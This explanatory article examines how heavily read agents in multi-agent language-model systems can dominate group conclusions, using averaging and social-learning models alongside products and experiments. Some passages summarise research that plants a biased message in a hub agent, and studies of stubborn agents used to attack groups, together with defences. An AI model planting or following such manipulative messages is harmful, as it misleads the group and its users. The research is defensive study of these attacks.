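# Concentrated influence and evidence quality in multi-agent AI systems

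## What would it mean for influence to override evidence in a group of AI agents?

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that work on a shared task and send one another messages. Each agent is usually a large language model, a program trained to continue text, with its own instructions and often with tools such as web search. Developers use these groups to research questions, review software and check one model's answer against another's. The agents' messages seldom have equal reach, since one agent may write something that all the others read while another's message reaches a single reader or nobody. Mathematical models of social learning, first built by social scientists to describe people, predict that an agent that has many readers but reads nobody itself can determine what the whole group believes, whatever evidence the others hold. Experiments with language models have given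 mixed support for this prediction.

Suppose a company asks four agents why its website went down. One agent, the lead, skims the customers' complaints and writes a summary blaming the network. The other three, A, B and C, each receive the summary and one document that the others don't have. A has the support tickets, B has the network provider's status page, and C has the database log, which shows that the database stopped four minutes before the first network error. The three workers answer, read one another's answers, and revise, but the lead never reads what they write. They end up blaming the network, as the summary did, even though C had the best document in the group.

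### How one agent reads another

When one agent sends another a message, the program that runs the group copies it into the receiving language model's context, which is the text the model processes before it writes anything. The context also includes the task, the agent's instructions and any documents the agent has. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies in which agents argue over several rounds. Of the 151 designs in those studies, 99.3% use ordinary language for the messages and 86.1% pass them on word for word. Most of the rest shorten them first. The usual method is to join the earlier arguments together and add them to the prompt.

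OpenAI offers a multi-agent feature, in beta for GPT-6.2 Astra and several related models, that starts each message with a short header giving its type, task and sender, followed by the text. OpenAI also adds standing instructions that describe all agents in the team as "equally intelligent and capable". An agent reading a message therefore knows who wrote it, but has to judge from the wording how much the writer knew.

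Agent i *reads* agent j when j's message or opinion is an input to i's update, the step in which i forms its next opinion. For a language model, this means j's message is in the context when i writes its next answer. The designer decides which agents read which. How much a message changes the reader's opinion depends on the model and can usually be seen only in its answers.

### Common arrangements

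In the simplest arrangement, the agents answer separately and a program counts the votes. In all-to-all debate, the agents also read each other's answers. In the two-round version in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), every agent first answers alone, then receives a list of all the other agents' first answers and may revise its own. Motger and colleagues found that 72.2% of designs link every agent to every other, though this figure includes debates between only two agents.

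Agents in a chain usually answer in turn, but researchers use "chain" for several arrangements. In *Corrupting Ties*, by Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), each agent reads only the one just before it. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, each agent reads everyone who has already answered. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), neighbours read each other. The difference matters here because the first agent in a one-way chain reads nobody, while an agent at the end of a two-way chain still reads its neighbour.

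In a star network, all messages between the other agents pass through one agent, the hub. The order of speaking matters as much as this wiring. In the star that Chataigner and colleagues built, the hub answers first, four outer agents read that answer before giving their own, and the hub then reads all four and decides. Similarly, in the centralised arrangement in *COOP²* (2026), a leader sends a message to all its followers, who wait for it before they respond. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the hub speaks only after six outer agents have sent it their judgments, which it combines in a single round. Both kinds of hub give the final answer, but a hub that speaks first also influences the opinions it later collects.

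A central agent or program may also just relay the other agents' answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinator that collects every agent's answer after each round and sends them all to every agent. Each agent therefore sees every other agent's answer, even though the network is a star with the coordinator at its center.

In several current products, a lead agent speaks first. In OpenAI's feature, a root agent creates subagents, writes the task for each, and chooses how much of its own conversation to share with them. Each subagent works in a separate context and returns its final answer directly to the agent that created it. Agents can also message one another while they work.

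Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental version in which agents read more from their peers. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each teammate receives a starting prompt from the lead but not the lead's conversation history. Teammates can then message each other by name, one recipient at a time, and the lead automatically receives each teammate's final answer.

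Unlike the lead in the website example, the lead in these products does read. But its first message arrives before the teammates have done any work. If that message contains a guess as well as a task, everyone who receives it starts from the same guess. Anthropic gives a related warning that investigating theories one after another biases later work towards the first one explored. It recommends having teammates try to disprove each other's theories, but offers no measurements in support.

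### The weight matrix

A graph records who reads whom, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each reading link. (Published diagrams often draw the arrow from writer to reader, the way the message travels.) A weight matrix, W, adds how much each link counts. Its entry w_ij is the share of agent i's update that comes from agent j, and each row adds up to 1. With invented numbers, the website example looks like this:

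| Reader | from Lead | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A row shows how much weight one agent gives each agent's current opinion, including its own, when forming its next opinion. C gives 0.4 to its own view, 0.4 to the lead's and 0.1 to each of the other workers'. A column shows how much weight each agent gives one agent's opinion. All three workers give the lead 0.4, whereas A and B each give C 0.1 and the lead gives C nothing.

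The lead's row has a 1 in its own column and zeros elsewhere, which marks it as a *non-reading source*, meaning an agent or group of agents whose opinion others read but which reads no one outside itself. Two leads that read only each other would also form a non-reading source.

A stubborn agent, which receives every message but never changes its answer, has the same row. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents as a way to attack a group. Averaging models, which apply a table like this one to the agents' opinions round after round, represent both agents identically. A designer needs to distinguish them, because sending the workers' replies to the lead might correct a lead that had never seen them but would not change a stubborn one.

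For language models, the numbers in W are normally estimates of behaviour, because a prompt can't set exactly how much an agent updates. Han and colleagues are an exception. Their models judged whether news claims were true, and a formula then combined each agent's verdict with its neighbours'. The formula used a fixed setting for how much each agent relied on itself and gave more weight to agents that reported more confidence.

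### Readers, belief, truth and evidence

It is easy to slide from "many agents read it" to "they believe it", and from there to "it is probably right" or "it must know something". An agent can have any of these properties without the others. ("Believe" means no more here than that the reader's answer moves towards the writer's.)

The experiment by Chataigner and colleagues distinguishes between whether other agents read an agent's message and whether it persuades them. Five copies of one model made yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers replaced a chosen agent's message with a sexist verdict and compared the result with a run in which they replaced nothing. An agent's position clearly mattered in the star network, where a central hub is connected to every outer agent. With the model Qwen3-8B, replacing the hub's first message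 changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, while replacing the messages of one, two or three outer agents changed almost none of the hub's final decisions.

An agent that changes its decision has not necessarily been persuaded. Qwen3-8B tended to move towards the planted verdict, but Gemma-4-26B-A4B, when placed in a chain or a ring, changed many decisions and on balance moved away from it.

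An agent can persuade a group whether or not it is right. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer a problem about prime numbers with 17, 17 and 13. The right answer is 13. After the agents exchange their reasoning, the two that said 17 find their mistake and switch. An immediate vote would have returned the wrong number, and the lone dissenter won the others over because its reasoning was better. Han and colleagues also observed groups that converged on a false verdict with high confidence, a risk that grew as each agent read output from more of the others. In the simplest model that Abedini and colleagues analyse, where ordinary agents have no lasting attachment to their first opinions, a single stubborn agent wins over every agent connected to it, regardless of its competence.

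An agent can also be right without having good evidence. It may be lucky, or its *model prior* may happen to be correct. The model prior is the answer an agent leans towards from training, before it reads anything from other agents or any task evidence. *Evidence quality* is how well an agent's private information separates the true answer from false ones. Suppose entries like the one in C's log appear in 90 of every 100 database failures and 10 of every 100 network failures. Such an entry separates the two causes well because it is nine times as common in database failures. Angry complaints are equally common in both, so they don't help identify the cause, however many there are.

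When the answer is a number, evidence quality is the inverse of the error variance, which equals the average squared error if the errors average zero. If the outage's start time has a typical error of one minute in C's log and ten minutes in A's support tickets, the variances are 1 and 100, so C's evidence is a hundred times as good as A's on that question.

Quality in this sense describes the information an agent holds, but other agents see only its message. C might write "probably the database" without mentioning the log. Evidence can also be lost through intermediaries. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that when subagents' findings have to pass through a lead agent, critical details are often lost or summarised away after several hand-offs. To keep agents from leaving evidence out of their messages, *The Deliberative Illusion* instructs each one to mention all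 its facts in its opening post. This helps to distinguish a group that ignores evidence from one that never saw it.

### Override, and how to detect it

Influence *overrides* evidence when the group's conclusion follows a heavily read agent even though less-read agents hold better evidence for a different conclusion. The website example looks like a case of this, but a single run cannot establish it. The three workers may run on the same model and share its prior, so they may all have leaned towards the network explanation before they read anything. In that case, the summary made no difference, and the group would have ignored the log whichever agent held it.

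Changing which agent holds the good evidence, while keeping the agents' positions fixed, would settle whether influence overrides evidence. The four agents, the model, the reading links and the set of documents stay the same in every run. In half the runs, C holds the database log and the lead holds the complaints. In the other half, they swap documents.

If the group answers "database" both times, it used the evidence regardless of who held it. If it answers "database" only when the lead holds the log, the log's effect depended on who held it, and the runs in which C held it are cases of override. If it answers "network" both times, a strong prior or a failure to understand the log is a more likely explanation than the lead's position. Adding some runs with no log would show whether the group answers "database" anyway.

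Each version needs many runs because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Chataigner and colleagues ran every set-up five times and also compared the runs without the planted message with one another. In three of their six model settings, answers varied substantially even among those runs, so only changes beyond that variation could count as effects of the message. They changed one message while keeping positions the same, which is half of the comparison needed. But all their agents started with identical information, so no agent had better evidence that the group could ignore. The 27% figure therefore measures influence, not whether influence overrode evidence.

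A group that follows a well-informed source has not failed. Concentrated influence is useful when the lead holds the log and the workers adopt its answer. The group would do worse if the workers insisted on the answers their complaints and status pages suggested. Han and colleagues found that the accuracy of their hub-based groups depended heavily on the hub's competence. This is as much a reason to put a good agent at the hub as it is to avoid hubs.

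A group can still reach the right answer when influence overrides evidence. The log's clock may have been wrong, and the network may really have failed first, in which case the group was lucky to follow the summary. Over many questions, however, the group will get a smaller share right than its agents' combined evidence would have allowed.

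## In averaging models, how much influence does an agent have if it reads no one?

If agents only average the opinions they read, a single agent that reads nobody ends up with all the influence, even when each reader gives it little weight. This can take many rounds, and it never happens if readers keep giving a modest weight to their own first opinions. With one source and nine readers that each give it a weight of 0.1, the source accounts for 27% of the readers' average opinion after three rounds, 65% after ten and 100% in the limit. If each reader also draws a fifth of every update from its own first opinion, the source's share levels off at 29%.

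### The DeGroot model

The social psychologist John French proposed an averaging model in 1956 to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to steer a group's opinion. Each person in it repeatedly adopts the plain average of the opinions on display, their own included. DeGroot (1974), in *Reaching a Consensus*, allowed the weights to differ. He wanted a procedure by which experts with different probability estimates could arrive at a shared one, and the same procedure works when each opinion is a single number. In matrix form it is one line:

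x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of the agents' opinions after t rounds, x(0) is the list of their first opinions, and W is the weight matrix. Agent i's next opinion is w_i1 times agent 1's current opinion, plus w_i2 times agent 2's, and so on. Because W stays the same every round, the opinions after t rounds are W^t x(0), where W^t is the product of t copies of W. Row i of W^t shows how much each agent's first opinion contributes to agent i's opinion after t rounds.

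Agents in this model don't track where an opinion came from, so a reader that receives the same unchanged message in every round counts it as new each time. This repeated counting gives an agent that reads no one its influence. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, repeated averaging usually has no good justification as rational learning, though it remains useful because it is simple.

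### A group in which everyone reaches everyone

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) works through a small case of French's model with three agents. Agent 2 reads agents 1 and 3, who each read only agent 2. Each agent averages its own opinion with those it reads, giving all of them equal weight.

| Reader | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 |
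|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **3** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These agents come to agree because each takes at least a third of its new opinion from agent 2. The rest is an average of current opinions, so it lies within their range. The range of new opinions is therefore at most two-thirds as wide as the old one. After ten rounds, it is less than 2% of its original width.

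In a larger group, there may be no agent that everyone reads directly. But if each agent reads every other, directly or through intermediaries, and gives some weight to its own current opinion, then after enough rounds everyone's opinion will partly reflect everyone else's. The same argument then applies to blocks of several rounds. Abramson's *Some Selected Consensus Approaches* restates a weaker condition for consensus from DeGroot, under which it is enough that, after some number of rounds, at least one agent has a positive weight in everybody's opinion. Agents need to give some weight to their own opinions because two agents that each adopted the other's opinion outright would swap views forever.

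To find the value on which the group settles, look for a set of weights p, adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of the opinions stays the same from one round to the next. That average is pᵀx(t) before an update and pᵀW x(t) after it. The two are equal for every possible set of opinions only if

pᵀW = pᵀ

A list of weights p with this property is a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1. The average weighted by p stays constant and all opinions eventually become equal, so the final opinion must be pᵀx(0). In the three-agent case, p is (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), so agent 2 has 1.5 times as much influence as either of its neighbours.

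In the equation, agent j's influence is the sum of its readers' influences, each multiplied by the weight that reader gives to j. An agent therefore gains more influence from readers that are influential themselves.

### One source that reads nobody

Suppose ten agents all read one another and give every opinion, including their own, a weight of 0.1. Each agent then has a tenth of the influence, and the group agrees after one round.

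If agent 1 stops reading the others, its row in W becomes a 1 followed by nine zeros. The other nine rows don't change, so each reader still gives a weight of 0.1 to every agent, itself included. The left eigenvector becomes (1, 0, ..., 0), because multiplying that vector by W gives agent 1's row, which is the same vector. Agent 1's influence on the final opinion therefore rises from 10% to 100%, even though no other agent gives it more weight than before.

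The rounds can be followed by hand. Set the source's opinion to 1 and all the readers' first opinions to 0, so that the readers' average, m(t), is also the source's share of it. Each reader takes 0.1 from the source and 0.9 from the readers' current average:

m(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.9 m(t), which gives m(t) = 1 − 0.9^t

The source's share of the readers' opinions is 10% after one round, 19% after two and 27% after three. It passes half in the seventh round and reaches 90% in the 22nd. Each round removes a tenth of what remains of the readers' first opinions. The first opinions never regain that share, because the source never takes them in and so can't pass them back.

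If each reader gives the source a weight w instead of 0.1, the source's share after t rounds is 1 − (1 − w)^t. A smaller weight slows the growth of this share but doesn't change its limit, which is 100%. With a weight of 0.01, the source has only 3% after three rounds and needs 69 rounds to reach half.

Adding readers doesn't help either, because the formula doesn't depend on how many there are. In a group of 100 agents that weight all opinions equally, the source's weight drops to 0.01, but the readers still converge on its opinion, only more slowly. It also doesn't matter how a reader divides the 0.9 between itself and the other readers. An agent that gives all of it to its own current opinion changes slowly, but that opinion has already moved towards the source.

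For unequal weights, or for readers that hear of the source only through others, it helps to divide W into blocks. Let W_rr hold the weights that readers give to readers, and W_rs the weights that they give to sources. With the sources' fixed opinions in x_s, the readers' opinions follow

x_r(t+1) = W_rr x_r(t) + W_rs x_s

At the limit the opinions on both sides are the same, so the readers settle at

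x_r = (I − W_rr)^-1 W_rs x_s

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the exponent −1 marks the matrix counterpart of division. This works whenever every reader reads a source directly or through a chain of other readers. The inverse is shorthand for an endless sum, I + W_rr + W_rr² + ..., and each term stands for a route of a different length. The first covers what readers take straight from the sources, the second what they take through one other reader, and so on. The readers' first opinions have dropped out altogether. Each row of (I − W_rr)^-1 W_rs adds up to 1, so if there is only one source, every reader ends up with exactly that source's opinion.

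### Several sources

When two agents that read no one hold different opinions, their readers settle somewhere in between. In an example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, one agent gives a third of its weight to itself and a third to each of two agents that never change their opinions. Its opinion ends up halfway between theirs, and the weight it gives itself has no effect on that result.

Readers of different sources may also end up disagreeing. Suppose that six of nine readers give a weight of 0.1 to source A and the other three give 0.1 to source B, while all nine divide the remaining 0.9 evenly among the readers. The readers' average settles at two-thirds A and one-third B, matching each source's share of readers. But A's readers end at 70% A and 30% B, while B's readers end at 60% A and 40% B. B's readers still end up closer to A because they give most of their weight to the readers as a group,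 most of whom read A.

A group of agents that reads no one outside itself acts like a single agent that reads no one, provided its members eventually agree. Suppose the group has two leads. The first gives a weight of 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to the second, and the second gives 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to itself. The left eigenvector of these weights is (2/3, 1/3). If all the other agents read the leads, directly or indirectly, everyone's final opinion is two-thirds the first lead's initial opinion and one-third the second's.

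### When the discussion stops early

Language models usually exchange only a few rounds of messages, so the limit can be a poor predictor of their conclusions. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (Bullo, Fagnani and Franci, 2019) studies the DeGroot model after a fixed number of rounds. An agent's influence on the group's average after k rounds is the average of its column in W^k, which can differ greatly from its influence in the limit.

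In an extreme case, one of ten agents, the source, reads nobody, a second, the editor, copies the source, and the other eight copy the editor. After one round, the eight hold the editor's first opinion, so that opinion makes up 80% of the group's average and the source's makes up 20%. After two rounds, everybody holds the source's opinion. Opinions travel only one reading link per round, so the influence of a source that few agents read directly takes time to show.

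When the other agents give it a higher weight, an agent that reads no one supplies most of their average within a few rounds. In the website example, each worker gives the lead a weight of 0.4, so the lead's share of the workers' average after t rounds is 1 − 0.6^t. That share is 40% after one round and 78% after three, when C's first opinion, based on the database log, supplies only 7%.

The number of rounds can also affect which answer the group gives. Suppose the source in the nine-reader example is certain that the network failed, while each reader starts at a probability of 0.2. The readers' average is 0.42 after three rounds, 0.48 after four and 0.53 after five. If the group reports whichever explanation it thinks more likely than not, it rejects the source's answer after four rounds but accepts it after five, although nobody has learned anything in between.

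This assumes that the weights stay fixed. Abramson describes an extension by Chatterjee and Seneta in which agents change their weights over time. Consensus still follows if, in infinitely many rounds, everyone gives some one agent at least a fixed minimum weight. It can follow even when agents harden their positions, as long as they do so slowly. If the readers harden theirs too quickly, they don't fully converge on the source's view. Suppose the nine readers give the source a weight of 0.1 in the first round and halve it each round after that. The source's share of their opinions then never exceeds 19%.

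Some evidence suggests that people's weights change. Abramson reports an experiment by Moskowitz and Bajgier in which groups estimated unknown quantities, such as the percentage of Purdue students on academic probation. The DeGroot model with constant weights did not appear to predict how their opinions developed. Predictions were considerably better when the model gave more weight to members whose own estimates had a narrower spread. The weights also tended to settle after several rounds.

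### Readers that hold on to their first opinions

Friedkin and Johnsen changed the DeGroot model in a different way. In Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, the conditions that formed a person's first opinion continue to act on it in every later round, alongside the opinions of others. Something similar could happen to agent C in the website example, since the database log is still in its context when it reads the other workers' answers. The model in its general form is

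x(t+1) = L W x(t) + (I − L) x(0)

L is a diagonal matrix that holds each agent's openness, a number between 0 and 1. An agent with openness 0.8 takes 80% of its next opinion from the weighted average in W and 20%, its anchoring, from its own first opinion. If every agent has openness 1, the equation becomes the DeGroot model. A non-reading source has openness 0, so it keeps its first opinion. The 1990 paper used a single openness for the whole group, and later work by the same researchers let it differ between agents.

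If the opinions settle at some x, then another round leaves them unchanged, so x = L W x + (I − L) x(0). Collecting the terms in x on one side gives (I − L W) x = (I − L) x(0), and therefore

x = V x(0), where V = (I − L W)^-1 (I − L)

The opinions settle here. Subtracting the equation for x from the update rule shows that the distance from the limit after each round is L W times the distance before it. If nobody's openness exceeds 0.8, the largest distance shrinks by at least a fifth every round. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that opinions still settle when some agents have openness 1, provided that each of them reads an anchored agent, directly or through others. Each row of V adds to 1, so each agent's final opinion is still a weighted average of initial opinions.

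Now give the nine readers an openness of 0.8. In each round a reader takes 0.08 from the source (0.8 times 0.1), 0.72 from the readers' current average and 0.2 from its own first opinion. With the source at 1 and the readers' first opinions at 0, the limit satisfies

m = 0.08 + 0.72 m, so m = 0.08 / 0.28 = 0.286

The readers' current opinions are mixtures of the source's opinion and the readers' first opinions, so in the long run only the weights on those two matter. The source has a weight of 0.08 and the first opinions have a weight of 0.2, so the source's share of the readers' long-run opinions is 0.08/0.28, or about 29%.

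The nine readers together act like one reader that gives itself a weight of 0.9. Friedkin and Johnsen analyze this case with two people, only one of whom is open to influence. That person moves towards the other by a constant fraction of the initial gap between their opinions, which is again 0.286 with the weights used here.

The next table shows the source's share of the readers' average for three different weights.

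| Weight on the source | Openness 1: 3 rounds | 10 rounds | Limit | Openness 0.8: 3 rounds | 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 3% | 10% | 100% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| **0.1** | 27% | 65% | 100% | 18% | 28% | 29% |
| **0.4** | 78% | 99% | 100% | 55% | 61% | 62% |

Without anchoring, the weight on the source affects only how quickly the source takes over. With anchoring, the weight also affects the final opinion, though a source with a weight of 0.4 still gets most of the influence. Abedini and colleagues derive several defences from a version of this model, including adding ordinary agents and lowering trust in a suspect one. In the DeGroot model, these two measures would only delay the takeover, but if the agents are anchored, they permanently reduce the source's share of influence.

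The table also shows that the two models can be hard to tell apart in a short experiment. At a weight of 0.1, the share after three rounds is 27% without anchoring and 18% with it, although the limits are 100% and 29%. By ten rounds the anchored group has almost finished moving, while the unanchored group still has a third of the way to go.

A little anchoring ends the source's total control. At a weight of 0.1, anchoring of 1% lowers the source's final share to 91%, and anchoring of about 9% lowers it to half. In the group that suspected the network, with openness of 0.8, the readers' average probability never rises above 0.43 however long the group talks, so the group doesn't adopt the source's answer.

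With anchoring, the readers no longer end up agreeing. Each reader's final opinion is about 29% the source's first opinion, 26% its own and 6% that of each of the other eight readers. Two readers that start ten points apart finish two points apart. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example with four agents whose first opinions are −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, and whose weights on one another vary. The third agent never changes its opinion. If the others are fully open, they all converge on its 0.6. With openness between 0.71 and 0.79, they end at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67.

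Anchored agents can hold all the influence even when they are a minority. Suppose that one of the nine readers has openness 0.8 and the other eight are fully open. The source then ends up with 81% of the readers' average and the anchored reader with 19%. The first opinions of the other eight have no effect, even on their own final opinions. *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model* (2024) notes that only stubborn agents, a term that includes partly anchored ones, have lasting influence. Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, proves that making a reader more open can never reduce a fixed source's share of anyone's final opinion.

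Anchoring protects the readers' own views if they form them before reading the source. If they read the source first, as happens with the lead agents in the products described earlier, they are partly anchored to it. When the source accounts for 40% of each reader's first opinion, its final share in the anchored group is 57% instead of 29%. To get the benefit of anchoring, a designer would have to let agents write down an answer before they read anyone else's.

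### Influence centrality and PageRank

Column j of V gives the weight of agent j's first opinion in each agent's final opinion. The average of that column is j's influence centrality, the weight of j's first opinion in the group's average final opinion. In the example with openness 0.8, the source's column has 1 for the source and 0.286 for each of the nine readers, so its influence centrality is 0.357. Each reader's influence centrality is 0.071, a fifth of the source's.

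Friedkin and Johnsen (2014), in *Two Steps to Obfuscation*, point out that the average can also exclude an agent's effect on itself. The source's influence is then 0.286, the same as its share of the readers' average. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, and they differ most in small groups.

If all agents have the same openness, influence centrality approaches the left eigenvector p of the DeGroot model as openness rises towards 1, as long as that model leads to consensus. Friedkin and Johnsen prove the underlying limit in an appendix to their 1990 paper. When openness is 0, no agent listens to any other, and each has an equal share of influence.

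When all agents in a group are equally open, influence centrality is the same quantity as PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998 to rank web pages. A link from one page to another corresponds to one agent reading another. Friedkin and Johnsen show that the two measures differ only in notation, and that Friedkin had published the measure in 1991.

Tracing an opinion back to its source shows the connection between influence centrality and PageRank. Suppose a walk starts at a randomly chosen agent. At each step, it moves with probability 0.8 to one of the agents that the current agent reads, picked according to the current agent's weights, and stops with probability 0.2. The chance of stopping at agent j is j's influence centrality. PageRank describes a person who follows links in the same way but jumps to a random page instead of stopping, which gives the same numbers.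 According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, Google's algorithm used a jump probability of 0.15, equivalent to openness 0.85. The source that reads no one corresponds to a page that links only to itself, where a visitor stays until the next jump.

Katz-Bonacich centrality, an older family of network measures, also adds up the routes by which others reach an agent and gives longer routes less weight. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to measure "social power" among language models. The paper's formula is identical to influence centrality when all agents are equally open.

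These shortcuts use only the reading links and their weights, so they fail when openness differs. In the group with a single anchored reader, all nine readers occupy the same position and have the same PageRank score, but eight of them have no influence.

Boudourides proposes a related measure. He turns each agent in turn into a fixed source, as if it had stopped reading the others, leaves everything else unchanged, and calculates how far the others would follow it. When the ten agents all read one another with equal weights and have openness 0.8, each agent's first opinion makes up 8% of every other agent's final opinion. If one of them stops reading, its share of the others' final opinions rises to 28.6%. In the DeGroot model, the same change raises its share from 10% to 100%.

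For language models, the accuracy of any such figure depends on the weights used to calculate it. Liu and colleagues argue that a diagram of who can read whom overstates how much information a group combines, because an agent with limited attention takes in only part of what reaches it and concentrates on a few prominent sources. They therefore calculate a second matrix for agents' actual influence. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, add that weights and anchoring vary with the question. An agent that dominates the group's answer to one question may have little influence on the next, even if the reading links stay the same.

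## Can readers' own evidence withstand sources that never listen?

Readers' own evidence can only partly withstand sources that never listen. A reader that receives new evidence every round can stop a source from completely taking over its belief, but only if that evidence offsets what the reader loses in each round of averaging. Even then, the reader may never become confident of the truth. If its evidence doesn't distinguish the source's answer from the right one, the source takes over completely. Under another common way of averaging, sources that keep gathering their own evidence take over however good the reader's evidence is.

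### Updating on evidence, then averaging

In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, agents start with an opinion and learn nothing afterwards except what others think. Salami, Ying and Sayed (2016), in *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, studied agents that also receive a private signal in every round. Each agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each of several hypotheses. It first updates this belief on its new signal by Bayes' rule, then averages the updated beliefs of the agents it reads, including its own:

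ψ_i(θ) = μ_i(θ) L_i(signal | θ) / (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

new μ_i(θ) = w_i1 ψ_1(θ) + w_i2 ψ_2(θ) + ...

Here μ_i(θ) is agent i's probability for hypothesis θ, L_i is the chance of the signal if θ is true, and ψ_i is the belief between the two steps. The weights are the entries of the matrix W.

Suppose agent C in the website example can send the database a test query every round. The query fails 80% of the time if the database is at fault and 20% of the time if the network is. To keep the sums short, we leave out A and B. C starts out 50% confident that the database is at fault, and a failed query raises that to 80%. C then averages its belief with the lead's, with a weight of 0.6 on its own and 0.4 on the lead's. Because the lead is certain that the network failed, C's confidence drops to 48%. A second failed query and another round of averaging leave it at 47%,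 although both queries pointed to the database.

### Groups in which everyone can reach everyone

The same rule works well when every source also reads others. Salami and colleagues restate an earlier theorem about strongly connected groups, in which each agent reads every other directly or through intermediaries and at least one gives some weight to itself. All agents in such a group eventually become certain of the truth, even if most of them have poor evidence.

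The theorem assumes that signals are independent from round to round and that at least one agent initially gives the truth a probability above zero. Each agent must also have some signal that favours the truth over every hypothesis the agent can distinguish from the truth. The agents' signals must together rule out every false hypothesis, though no single agent's signals have to. For example, if A can only tell a network failure from other causes and B can only tell a database failure from other causes, the two can still work out that a faulty software release brought the website down.

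This works because, for each false hypothesis, someone's evidence keeps lowering their belief in it, and averaging spreads that decrease to everyone. A non-reading source that believes a false hypothesis restores some of that belief every round.

An agent that reads others only a little doesn't prevent learning, but it can make it very slow. In *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference*, Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022) derived a limit on the speed of learning. In the long run, the group's belief in a false hypothesis can't shrink at a rate faster than any one agent's Kullback-Leibler divergence minus ln(its weight on itself). The divergence is the average amount that one signal adds to the log odds of the truth against the false hypothesis. It is 0.83 for C's query, 0.08 for a query that gives the right indication 60% of the time, and zero for a useless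 one.

An agent with a weight of 0.99 on itself and a divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the rate at which the group's belief in the false hypothesis falls to about 2% per round. At that rate, the belief takes about 35 rounds to halve, however good everyone else's evidence is. Whether an agent gives others a weight of 1% or 0% determines whether the group ever learns the truth, but makes almost no difference over ten rounds.

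### Sources that read nobody

Salami and colleagues let the correct answer differ between groups of agents in one-way graphs. Suppose three data centres fail on the same day. Agent 1 investigates the first, where the network failed, and agent 2 investigates the second, where the database failed. Neither reads the other agents, and both learn the right answer for their own site. Agent 3 investigates the third site, where a faulty software release caused the failure. It gives a weight of 0.1 to agent 1, 0.2 to agent 2 and 0.7 to itself.

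Suppose also that agent 3's tests give the same results whichever of the three causes is at work. Its Bayesian updates then leave its beliefs unchanged, so only the averaging changes them. Its belief in a network failure settles where x = 0.1 + 0.7x, which is 1/3. Its belief in a database failure settles where x = 0.2 + 0.7x, which is 2/3. Its belief in the software release, the true cause, settles where x = 0.7x, which is zero.

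Salami and colleagues prove the general version, in which each reader's belief settles at a fixed mixture of the sources' beliefs, in the same proportions that plain averaging would produce if the sources' beliefs never changed. The theorem requires every signal a reader might receive to be exactly as likely under each source's truth as under the reader's own. The paper's abstract describes one-way reading as hindering some agents "regardless of their local observations", which is broader than this theorem establishes.

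The condition also means that the result is not a case of override, because no reader has evidence against the sources' answers for the group to ignore. Agent 3 mistakenly treats reports about other sites as reports about its own. If all three sites had failed for the same reason, the same trust would have led it to the right answer.

Agent 3 also can't discover the mistake by testing its predictions. Salami and colleagues show that readers in this position come to predict their own future signals correctly even though they hold the wrong belief, because the sources' hypotheses and the true one predict the same signals.

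They checked the theorem in a simulation with eight agents over 7,000 rounds. Agents 1 to 3 formed one source group, agents 4 and 5 formed another, and agents 6 to 8 were readers. The readers' beliefs converged to the values that the theorem predicts:

| Reader | Weight on first group | Weight on second group | Weight on readers | Final belief in first group's truth | Final belief in second group's truth |
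|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| **7** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| **8** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 78.2% | 21.8% |

Agent 7 reads no source directly, but its belief comes entirely from theirs. Agent 8 directly reads only the first group, but a fifth of its belief comes from the second group's answer, which reaches it through agent 6.

### Which beliefs can sources produce?

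In *Belief Control Strategies for Interactions over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, Salami, Ying and Sayed (2018) used the formula in reverse. They asked which beliefs someone could produce in readers by adjusting the weights that readers give to sources, while the weights among readers stay fixed. Readers set the weights on sources themselves, but Salami, Ying and Sayed suggest that advertising or reputation could shift them.

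In one of their examples, agent 7 gives a weight of 0.3 to agent 6, 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to agent 8 and the remaining 0.3 to sources. The three readers, agents 6, 7 and 8, can reach target beliefs of 80%, 70% and 75% in the first group's answer, but not 80%, 20% and 30%. In the second case, the readers' beliefs would contribute 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 34% to agent 7's belief, which is above its 20% target even before counting the sources.

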